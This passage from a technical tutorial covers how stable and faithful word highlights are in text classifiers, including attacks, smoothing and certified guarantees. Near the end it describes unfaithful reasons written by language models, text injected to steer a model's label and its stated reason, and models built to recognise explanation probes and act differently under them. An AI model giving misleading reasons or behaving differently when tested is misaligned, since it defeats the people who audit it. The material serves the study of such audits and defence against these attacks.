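In the depot example, the saliency map switched to different words because the score's gradient changed direction, even though the score itself barely changed. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the word vectors, a small change $\delta$ in those vectors changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Most defenses therefore either lower the curvature or average the gradient over a region.

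One way to lower the curvature is to round off the corner in ReLU. Softplus is a smooth replacement with a setting $\beta$ that controls how sharply it bends:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) restates a 2019 theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues that the gradient changes by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance between the two inputs. The table shows the effect on the depot example, where the score is $a$ plus ReLU or softplus of $b-a$.

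| Function | Message ends in | Share of the gradient through $a$ (shipment, depot) | Share through $b$ (northern, dawn or daybreak) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ReLU | "before dawn" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ReLU | "before daybreak" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | "before dawn" | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | "before daybreak" | 0.48 | 0.52 |

If each number depends equally on its two words, the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions rises from 0 to 0.98. But software that shows the top two words still switches from "shipment" and "depot" to "northern" and "daybreak", because the two pairs are nearly tied. A defense can therefore score very high on cosine similarity without helping the analyst.

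Changing the activation function in a network that is already trained can also destroy its accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, its attributions hardly changed under attack, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten categories. BERT and most of its relatives already use a smooth activation function, so they have little to gain from this change.

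### Training on changes in attribution

Training a classifier on adversarial text may also make its highlights more stable. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) compared this approach with FAR (a framework for robust attributions), which penalizes changes in attribution directly. FAR came from earlier work on images.

FAR changes both halves of adversarial training. The search looks for a rewording that raises the loss, moves the attributions, or does some of each:

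$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde x\in A(x)}\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,L(\tilde x,y;\theta)+\gamma\,d\big(g(\tilde x),g(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce both:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big\{(1-\lambda)\,L(x^{*},y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\big(g(x^{*}),g(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. Of the two rewordings of the depot message from the beginning, the one with "delivery" and "warehouse" has a loss of 1.17 and, say, moves the attributions by 0.2. The one with "daybreak" has a loss of 0.09 and moves them by 1. Ordinary adversarial training picks the first because its loss is higher. With $\gamma=0.85$, the first has a value of 0.35 and the second 0.86, so FAR trains on the second.

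On images, the search can follow the gradient to any nearby point. For text, Ivankay and colleagues use their own attack, also called DARE. It ranks words by the gradient of the attribution distance, uses a language model to generate up to five replacements that fit the context of each word, and keeps the one that changes the attributions most relative to the change in text. The language model must suit the field. On cancer abstracts, the top five predictions from PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, included the hidden word 91% of the time, compared with 73% for DistilBERT.

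They tested on three collections: 1,852 abstracts labelled with the hallmarks of cancer they discuss, 215,063 patient reviews of drugs in five rating classes, and 59,647 discharge summaries from intensive care (MIMIC-III) labelled with diagnosis codes. The attack could change 5% of the words, or 0.5% in the discharge summaries. The first three numeric columns give the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the attack. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds.

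| Texts | Training | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Attention | F1, unaltered text |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Cancer abstracts | FAR | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
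| Drug reviews | FAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Adversarial training helped Integrated Gradients a lot on the abstracts and not at all on the other two collections. FAR helped on both collections where it has results. Ivankay and colleagues used only Integrated Gradients during FAR training, but the other methods became steadier too. The ratio of change in attributions to change in text fell by 38% to 76%, depending on the collection and the method.

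With FAR, clean accuracy rose from 90% to 92% on the drug reviews but fell from 95% to 92% on the abstracts. The drop on the abstracts understates the damage, because most labels don't apply to most abstracts and a classifier is scored as correct for leaving them off. F1 fell by nine points, and precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, fell from 78% to 62%.

Training with FAR also takes a lot of memory. Attributions are gradients, so penalizing changes in them means differentiating through a gradient computation, which requires holding several passes through the network in memory at once. The batch size had to drop from 128 abstracts to 4. Memory is probably also why there are no FAR results for the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words.

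These gains would probably shrink against a different attacker, because the FAR models were tested against the same search they trained on, while the adversarially trained models had trained against A2T. Ivankay and colleagues state that DARE gives no guaranteed lower limit on robustness. Some of the swaps also change the facts, so part of the measured movement in the highlights may be legitimate. In one drug review, "blood sugar control" became "blood pressure control", and in one abstract the "warburg effect" became the "pasteur effect".

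### Lower curvature from ordinary training

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a much cheaper route, which is to raise the learning rate, the size of each weight update. With large updates, training can't settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, because it keeps jumping out. If $G_\theta$ is the curvature with respect to the weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, earlier work gives $\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\le 2/\eta$ near the end of training. A second known result links this to $G_x$, the curvature with respect to the input:

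$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c\,\eta}.$$

The bounds hold on average, and $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and of the signals passing through the layers. If $c$ doesn't fall, raising the learning rate tenfold lowers the limit on input curvature tenfold.

The experiments measured the largest change in the direction of the attributions, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a convolutional network, a high learning rate cut this change from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty on the gradient did about as well (0.11 and 84%), but training took about four times as long. For a vision transformer, a high learning rate cut the change from 0.11 to 0.07, with a lower rate for the last layer to keep training stable.

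A high learning rate often doesn't make attention weights steadier. Softmax forces the weights to sum to one, and a high learning rate tends to concentrate them on a few tokens. If all the weight can sit on one of two tokens, an attack may be able to move it from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If neither weight can exceed 0.6, the largest possible move is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. Kernel-based attention doesn't require the weights to sum to one. With it, a high learning rate did make attention maps steadier, though the result depended heavily on the activation function.

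All of these experiments used images. The method is hard to apply to text for two reasons. Its derivation doesn't cover adaptive optimizers, and Ivankay and colleagues used an adaptive optimizer to fine-tune all their text models. Kernel-based attention also can't reuse pretrained weights, so a builder would lose the pretraining that makes BERT useful.

The evidence for explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT) also comes only from images. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds three terms to the usual loss. The first penalizes changes in the label scores and the saliency map under attack, the second pulls the map towards a reference map of where the evidence should be, and the third encourages consistent behaviour on blends of two images. On one collection of photographs, accuracy under attack was 98.2%, compared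 with 77.4% for the best competing method, and training took 16% longer. The reference map is the image in greyscale, which has no counterpart in text, so a text version would probably need people to mark the relevant words.

### Averaging, and choosing another method

Averaging needs no retraining. SmoothGrad, the best-known version, adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the input many times and averages the gradients:

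$$\bar g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

Suppose the noise makes $b-a$ vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $b$ exceeds $a$ in 38% of the copies of the original depot message and 54% of the copies of the reworded one, so the attributions shift by 16 points instead of switching completely. With 100 copies, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the analyst may see slightly different highlights on each run, as with LIME.

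Hiding words at random also works, and suits text better. If each copy keeps four of the eight words, one changed word can affect only half of the average, just as it can affect only some of the votes in randomized smoothing. Proofs about highlights build on this limit. But the average describes how the classifier behaves on altered copies, so if the label comes from a single run on the full message, the highlights may not quite explain that decision.

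A builder could also switch to a method that depends less on the slope at one point, such as Integrated Gradients. In the image tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, its attributions for the ordinary convolutional network changed by only 0.10, compared with 0.61 for plain gradients. On the biomedical abstracts, cosine similarity was 0.06 for Integrated Gradients and 0.67 for saliency, but much of that gap may come from the measure. Saliency scores, as usually computed, can't be negative, and two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Integrated Gradients can give negative scores, so unrelated lists have a similarity near zero. The two methods' scores therefore can't be compared directly, and 0.67 is not evidence that saliency highlights are stable.

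SHAP doesn't use slopes. Suppose we treat "shipment" and "depot" as one unit and "northern" and the word for dawn as another, and that deleting a pair brings its number to zero. The attributions are then 0.48 and 0.45 for the original message, and 0.45 and 0.46 for the reworded one. The values change little, but their order still flips. No attribution method can prevent this when two groups of words support the label almost equally. The software could instead highlight every word whose attribution is close to the highest, which here means all four.

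### Passing on only the displayed words

Extracted rationales avoid attributions. A selector processes the whole document and marks each word (or sentence) to be kept or deleted, and a predictor labels what is left. If the selector keeps "shipment" and "depot", the predictor receives only those two words, so the analyst sees exactly what the predictor received. This holds only if the predictor takes the words themselves as input, because vectors that the selector computed from the whole document would carry information about the deleted words.

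The design might also protect the label, since hostile text that the selector leaves out never reaches the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a sentence at the start or end of each document. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The table compares an ordinary BERT with VIB, which combines a selector and a predictor. The figures are accuracies, except for SQuAD's F1 scores.

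| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | VIB, clean | VIB, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| Yes/no questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Finding answers (SQuAD) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

VIB lost fewer points than BERT on four of the five tasks. On SQuAD it still finished behind because it started much lower, and on MultiRC it finished less than a point ahead. The benefit was large only on the beer reviews.

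In the hotel reviews, the task was to judge cleanliness. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. It had learned to pick words about cleanliness, regardless of what they described. A sender who knows the classifier's topic can guess such words.

Training the selector on passages people had marked as evidence made this worse. On MultiRC, it matched the human choices better but also picked the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training document and teaching the selector to leave them out did help. This raised VIB's accuracy under attack on fact checking from 82.6% to 87.0%, although the Wikipedia sentences had nothing in common with the attack. None of these attacks adapted to the model, and Chen and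 colleagues expected strong gradient-based attacks would probably break every model they tested.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that targets the displayed words instead of the label. The attacker has the model's weights and searches for 25 tokens to insert, in five groups of five. The same tokens must work on every document in a collection. One version pushes the selector away from its original choices, and the other tries to make it choose only the inserted tokens. Both penalize changes in the prediction.

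All five kinds of model tested, on five collections, proved fragile. In one beer-review model, the highlights shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens in 57% of the affected reviews. Neither BERT nor training on human-marked evidence prevented this. Adversarial training for labels didn't significantly help, and it made one model's highlights easier to move. The inserted tokens also worked on other models, with slightly less effect, so a sender who can attack only a similar model could still use them. However, they are often gibberish, and an analyst who sees "yet coincidentally first as given" among the highlights has a good reason to open the message. The form for the depot message doesn't permit insertions at all, so these results don't show how well word swaps alone would work.

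Even without an attacker, the words that the predictor sees may not explain its label. The selector processes the whole document, so training can produce a code between selector and predictor in which, for example, a comma stands for "positive" and a full stop for "negative". The label is then correct and the display accurately shows what the predictor received, but the analyst can't learn from it what in the document led to the label.

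### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

A prompted language model can return a quote or a written reason along with its label. Software can easily check that a quote appears word for word in the message, which rules out invented quotes. But the check can't show that the quoted words led to the label. The model generates a written reason like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the computation behind the label.

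Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reason a model gives for its answer can differ from what caused the answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. The experiment altered the examples in the prompt and used models that are now old, so it doesn't measure how often rewording a document would lead a current model to give a misleading reason.

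A more direct method is for a document's author to insert text that the model treats as an instruction. One successful insertion could control both the label and the reason given for it. Saliency maps and deletion tests are at least calculated separately, so the model's written output can't change them.

A builder can make the label depend on the quote by using two calls. The first asks for the quote, and the second receives only the quote and returns the label. This is an extracted rationale with language models as selector and predictor, so the analyst again sees the text that the second call received. It also has the same weakness, since inserted text can control which quote the first call returns.

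### Stable and wrong

Even a very stable attribution map can highlight a misleading region, as Chen and colleagues point out in their work on EGAT. For example, a method that always highlights "the" and "before" would pass every stability test in this section. Ivankay and colleagues assume, without testing it, that their attributions reflect the classifier's behaviour to some extent.

Two deletion tests give a basic check of faithfulness, meaning how well the highlights match what the classifier uses. If $f(x)$ is the score of the predicted label and $h$ the set of highlighted words, then

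$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }h),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(h\text{ alone}).$$

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because deleting them removes the evidence for the label, and low sufficiency, because they support the label alone. Here are the values for the message ending in "before daybreak", again assuming that deleting a pair sets its number to zero.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
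|---|---:|---:|
| the, before | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| northern, daybreak | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| shipment, depot | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| shipment, depot, northern, daybreak | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The useless highlights fail both tests. Each of the two pairs is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the other pair can support the label without it. Only the list of four passes both tests, and only that list stays the same, except for the swapped word, when the sender replaces "dawn" with "daybreak". The sufficiency test alone would have missed the problem with the pairs. EGAT had the best comprehensiveness on five of eight image collections but the best sufficiency on only one.

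As with LIME and SHAP, the odd fragments that deletion leaves can distort the scores. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) addresses this by changing the classifier. Its method, DiET, looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction nearly the same when everything else is replaced. It also trains the classifier to tolerate the replacement while staying close to the original model's predictions. The method was tested only on images. For text, a classifier trained on copies with hidden words, as in randomized smoothing, should suit the deletion tests better than an ordinary one. A builder can also repeat the tests with the same number of randomly chosen words, and distrust any highlights that don't score clearly better than the random words.

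## Guarantees for highlighted words

A guarantee about highlighted words has to hold for every text in some set, whereas a deletion test runs the classifier on only one shortened text. Three such guarantees are easy to confuse.

| Guarantee | What may vary | What stays the same | Where researchers have proved it for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution robustness | The wording of the message | The top words | Attention weights only, mostly for changes far smaller than a word swap |
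| Sufficient reason | The wording of everything except the highlights | The label | Networks with up to 20,000 parameters |
| Stability | How many of the other words the classifier sees | The label | RoBERTa with random masking |

Only attribution robustness would stop the sender who swaps "dawn" for "daybreak". In the network whose score is the larger of $a$ and $b$, suppose "shipment" and "depot" keep $a$ above 0.5 whatever the other words are, and "northern" and "daybreak" do the same for $b$. Then each pair is a sufficient reason for the label "relevant", and each is stable, because showing more words can't bring the score below 0.5. Both guarantees would still hold if the swap moved the highlights from one pair to the other. Sufficiency and stability are still useful because they rule out highlights like "the" and "before", which don't support the label at all.

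### Words that fix the label

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, search for the smallest set of words that fixes the label. They hold those words constant and let every other word's vector range over a box around its nearest neighbours, as in interval bound propagation. Let $M$ be the classifier and $B_E(x)$ the set of permitted inputs that agree with $x$ on the words in $E$. Then $E$ is a sufficient reason if

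$$M(x')=M(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in B_E(x).$$

One of their algorithms starts with the empty set of words and passes it to a verification program. The program either proves that keeping the words in the set fixed guarantees the label, or returns a counterexample, which is a permitted input with a different label. If a counterexample changes "shipment" and "dawn", any sufficient reason must contain at least one of those words, since otherwise the counterexample would still be allowed. The algorithm picks the smallest set that includes a word from every counterexample so far, then runs the verifier again. The first set to pass is as small as possible.

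Proving such a guarantee takes many verification runs, so it works only on small networks. La Malfa and colleagues used networks with at most 20,000 parameters, compared with over 100 million in BERT. Their word vectors had five numbers each, and their texts had up to 100 words. In a small test with a different kind of region, the average time one of their algorithms took per text rose from 8 seconds to 42 minutes when the permitted distance grew tenfold.

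The result also depends heavily on how much the other words may change. *VeriX* (2022), a related method, describes the two extremes. The smallest set is empty if the classifier already resists every permitted change, and it is the whole input if changing any single feature can flip the label. A defender who has fully protected the depot message's label against the permitted swaps would therefore have to allow larger changes to get any highlights. At the other extreme, La Malfa and colleagues give a ten-word film review for which the smallest set was the whole review.

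The search can also reveal a flaw in the classifier. If every sufficient reason includes a director's name, then changing names alone can change the classifier's prediction about the film.

### Revealing a few more words

An analyst may read a few words beyond the highlights. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls an explanation incrementally stable with radius $r$ if the highlights alone get the same label as the highlights plus any $r$ or fewer hidden words. If "The before" is labeled "irrelevant" and keeps that label when any one or two hidden words are added, it is stable with radius 2, even though the full message is labeled "relevant". The paper therefore defines a separate property, consistency, which requires the highlights alone to get the same label as the full text.

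Checking stability directly means trying every combination of hidden words. The depot message has six words besides "shipment" and "depot", so there are only 64 combinations, or 22 if at most two words are added. With 30 hidden words there are about a billion.

Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) avoids the search by changing the classifier. Like the smoothing used to certify labels, it averages over many copies with randomly hidden words. If each copy keeps a word with probability $\lambda$, and $h$ is the original classifier, the smoothed score is

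$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[h(x\odot s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the random mask and $\odot$ means that the classifier sees only the words that the mask keeps.

Now add one word to the highlights. In a share $1-\lambda$ of the copies, the mask hides that word anyway, so nothing changes. In the rest, a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. The average therefore moves by at most $\lambda$, and by at most $\lambda r$ for $r$ added words. This makes the smoothed classifier Lipschitz in which words it sees, with constant $\lambda$. In the worst case, the winning label's score $g_A$ falls by $\lambda r$ while the runner-up's score $g_B$ rises by the same amount, so the certified radius is

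$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda},$$

rounded down. The gap between the scores can't exceed 1, so the guarantee never reaches more than $1/(2\lambda)$ added words.

| Share of words kept, $\lambda$ | Largest possible radius | Radius if the gap is 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2 |

The proof holds even if the mask doesn't choose each word independently. For example, one could divide the eight words of the depot message into four pairs and make four copies, each showing one pair. Every word then appears in a quarter of the copies, and revealing one more word changes only one copy. Xue and colleagues use 64 masks built in a similar way. Running the classifier on all 64 masked copies gives the exact average, so the certificate needs no confidence level, unlike certificates for smoothed labels.

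The masks also hide some of the highlighted words, and this is a serious problem when few words are highlighted. If the software highlights only "shipment" and "depot", and the masks keep each word independently with a 25% chance, 56% of the copies are blank. A blank copy gets the same score whatever the message was about. If the classifier confidently labels blank text "irrelevant", the smoothed label for the two highlights will also be "irrelevant". With ten highlighted words, only 6% of the copies are blank. MuS is therefore better suited to software that highlights a large part of a document than to software that highlights only two words.

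Xue and colleagues tested MuS on two image classifiers and on RoBERTa with TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. They trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$ on randomly masked inputs. Accuracy fell as the masks hid more, but RoBERTa and the image transformer lost less accuracy than a convolutional network. When they attacked the image transformer's explanations instead of certifying them, the label often stayed the same after changes to up to half of the image, so the certified radii probably understate robustness by a wide margin. SHAP tended to need the fewest highlighted features to reach a radius of 1, and plain gradients the most, but Xue and colleagues consider the differences too small to be decisive.

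They also certify the reverse case, in which unhighlighted words are removed from the full text. These radii tend to be larger because the classifier sees more of the text. Together the two radii could cover every selection of the unhighlighted words. For a 40-word message with ten highlights, each radius would have to be 15, so $\lambda$ could be at most 1/30. A copy of the full message would then show just over one word on average.

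### Estimating how often the label survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the worst case with an average. (This is not the Jin behind TextFooler, and two of the researchers also worked on MuS.) They call the original property hard stability and the new one soft stability. Its measure is the stability rate

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\text{the label stays the same}\big],$$

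where $\alpha'$ is the highlights plus a random choice of up to $r$ other words, with every possible choice equally likely.

Their algorithm draws $N$ such choices, runs the classifier on each and reports the share $\hat\tau_r$ that keep the label. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\tau_r-\tau_r|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

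is enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. An error of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes 1,060 samples, however long the document is. The algorithm works with any classifier and needs no smoothing, so the defender gives up no accuracy.

Jin and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa with 10,653 tweets from six parts of TweetEval, on tasks such as detecting irony, hate and offensive language. They highlighted a quarter of the tokens, chosen by LIME, SHAP, two gradient methods or at random. On images, LIME and SHAP gave the most stable highlights, and every method beat random choice. On the tweets, the methods were much harder to tell apart, so the stability rate gives little help in choosing a highlighting method for text. They used 150 samples per tweet, which gives an error of up to 0.1 at 90% confidence. That is coarse for one tweet, but averages over thousands of tweets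 are much more precise.

They also report stronger guarantees than MuS, but the guarantees are of different kinds. MuS proves that no choice of added words changes the label, while the stability rate measures how many choices do. Even so, MuS was competitive on RoBERTa for small radii when it kept only an eighth of the words.

Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, generally made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy, though MuS can prove almost nothing at that level. To explain the added stability, they split the score into contributions from sets of words, where each contribution counts only if the classifier sees the whole set. A random mask keeps all the words in a set $T$ with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so smoothing multiplies that set's contribution by the same factor.

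In the SHAP example, the score was 0.20 without "shipment" and "depot", and the two words contributed 0.40 and 0.25 separately and a further 0.08 together. If smoothing with $\lambda=0.5$ masks only these two words, the score is

$$0.20+0.5(0.40)+0.5(0.25)+0.25(0.08)=0.545.$$

Smoothing shrinks the contributions that could destabilise an explanation, but it also shrinks the evidence for the label. If "relevant" requires a score above 0.5, the margin drops from 0.43 to 0.045. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate, but they assume that the margin stays the same. The measured improvement on tweets is therefore better evidence than their theorem.

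### One exception among thousands

Sampling can easily miss a rare exception, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a document has 30 words that aren't highlighted, and the analyst may read up to three of them. The number of possible additions is

$$\binom{30}{0}+\binom{30}{1}+\binom{30}{2}+\binom{30}{3}=4{,}526 .$$

Jin and colleagues also offer a test for hard stability, which passes if every sampled choice keeps the label. It needs

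$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

samples, which is 90 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$. If exactly one of the 4,526 possibilities flips the label, all 90 samples miss it with probability $(1-1/4526)^{90}$, or about 98%. The theorem behind the test is still correct, because it promises only that a random addition will change the label at most 5% of the time. But that is a statement about soft stability, and the name "hard stability" suggests much more. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that their certificates are statistical rather than adversarial.

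The test is better at detecting a single powerful word. If one word flips the label whenever it appears, 436 of the 4,526 choices are harmful, and 90 samples will almost certainly include at least one of them. However, the stability rate would still be 90.4%, which may reassure an analyst who doesn't know that one particular word always changes the label.

An average is also hard to interpret here because an analyst is more likely to read the words on either side of a highlight than three random words, and the document's author chooses those neighboring words.

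In this example, trying every choice is better than sampling. It takes 4,526 runs and is certain to find the one harmful choice, while random sampling needs about 20,800 samples to find it with 99% probability. For comparison, RanMASK uses 6,000 runs to label and certify a single document. Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as more added words are allowed, since allowing up to five gives 174,437 choices.

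La Malfa and colleagues measured the gap between random and worst cases. They used Anchors, a 2018 method by the researchers who made LIME, to pick words that almost always preserve the prediction when a language model replaces the other words at random. The precision of the chosen words is the share of random replacements that preserve the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues then checked whether these words were also sufficient reasons.

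| Network and texts | Average precision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Highlights that survived more than 99% of random replacements almost never survived the worst case. The table probably overstates the danger from real rewording, because the boxes contain many points that aren't words, and a counterexample may be one of them. The table also covers only a small sample of texts. But the gap between the random and worst-case results is so wide that high precision shouldn't count as evidence of protection against an attacker.

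The same problem affects random tests of attribution robustness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026), which studies images, notes that no finite random sample can cover every direction in which an input might change, so it supplements random tests with a gradient search for the change that alters the attributions most.

### Keeping the same words on top

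Most proofs of attribution robustness are for images. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an image and add Gaussian noise to each. They score each feature by the fraction of copies in which its gradient is among the largest.

Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the distance by which an attacker may change the image. At least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the top $K$ if

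$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]})-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge h_{[2K-i]},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. To keep three of the top five, the third feature must stay above the seventh. If the third has an average of 0.60 and $\rho/\sigma$ is 0.1, the seventh may have at most 0.52. This leaves out sampling error, which can be large. With the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad, two features of an ordinary image would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, and even then plain SmoothGrad gave no useful guarantee, which is why they turned to votes.

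*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels in a similar way and covers twelve attribution methods. Both proofs limit the distance an input may move, which suits word swaps poorly because a single swap can move the input far. In the invented coordinates used earlier, "depot" and "storehouse" are 4.24 apart. Bringing $2\rho/\sigma$ down to even 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5, twice the distance between the two words.

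Interval bounds suit word swaps better. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) first compute a range for every number in the network, then work backwards through the layers to get a range for every gradient. This takes about as much computation as running the network four times, and training can use the bounds to make gradients steadier. In the depot example, $b-a$ is −0.03 with "dawn" and 0.01 with "daybreak". The range for $b-a$ includes zero, so the slope of the ReLU could be anything from 0 to 1, and the method correctly does not certify the highlights.

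The method accepts any box as its input, so it could use the boxes that Jia and colleagues draw around substitution sets. But Wicker and colleagues tested only tabular data and images, and their main method assumes layers that multiply inputs by fixed weights. Attention layers don't satisfy this assumption, and the bounds would loosen with depth, as they do for labels. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) certifies the top pixels of another kind of map on traffic signs. The smallest successful attacks were four to five times as large as the largest changes its method could certify.

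For text, the closest result concerns attention weights. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that the tokens with the largest weights stay the same when every token's vector moves slightly. Their September paper uses the fact that attention weights sum to one, which plain interval bounds ignore. Suppose there are three weights, with bounds of 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The bounds alone would allow the first two to both be 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can't exceed 0.3 and the first is always the largest.

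They applied the method to GPT-2 and a very small version of BERT. Each attention head in these models computes its own set of weights. In one GPT-2 head, the top token was provably the same in all 60 test sentences when each number could move by 0.0005, and in 95% of them at 0.001. At 0.002, all four heads they examined failed. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest real token. A second test, on the small BERT, used regions built from five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a sender would do. The rate in that test was 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for another. For later layers, the method relies on a sampled error estimate multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a strict proof. The old objection to attention weights as explanations still applies.

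Sarpong and Commey still list certified attributions as a direction for future research. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Goldwasser and Hooker for stable SHAP and LIME rankings, but it addresses the random noise in those methods when the text is unchanged, not the effect of rewording.

The voting idea of Levine and colleagues could extend to text if random masking replaced Gaussian noise. Suppose each copy of a 40-word message shows four words, and the software picks highlights in each copy. If the sender changes two words other than "shipment", at least one of them appears in 15% of the copies that show "shipment", and the other 85% are unchanged. The share of these copies in which the software highlights "shipment" can therefore change by at most 15 percentage points. The same limit applies to every other unchanged word, so "shipment" stays ahead of any unchanged word that it led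 by more than 30 points.

The changed words have no such limit. The sender might find two substitutes that the software highlights in every copy, and these could push "shipment" down two places. A builder could display two extra words to allow for this. The highlights would still describe the altered copies rather than the full message, as other averaged highlights do.

For the depot message, a defender can prove attribution robustness by checking every permitted wording directly. Exact SHAP values for eight words take 256 runs of the classifier, so all 24 permitted wordings take 6,144 runs. The defender can then see whether any permitted swap moves the words for the goods and the place out of the top two.

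## Checking a supplied model for deceptive explanations

LIME and SHAP rely on a classifier's scores for fragments of a message, and whoever trained the classifier can make it score fragments differently from whole messages. This attack is built into the model's weights, so it works on every message without any rewording of the text.

Suppliers can have reasons to give deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) mentions insurers who illegally use private health information, and companies that want to keep competitors from copying a model. Suppose the analyst's supplier has a stake in a haulier called Orrin and has trained the classifier to label any message naming that firm "irrelevant".

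### A model that recognizes the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a deceptive model from a biased classifier $f$, a harmless classifier $\psi$ and a detector. They trained the detector to tell real inputs from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes. The combined model is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

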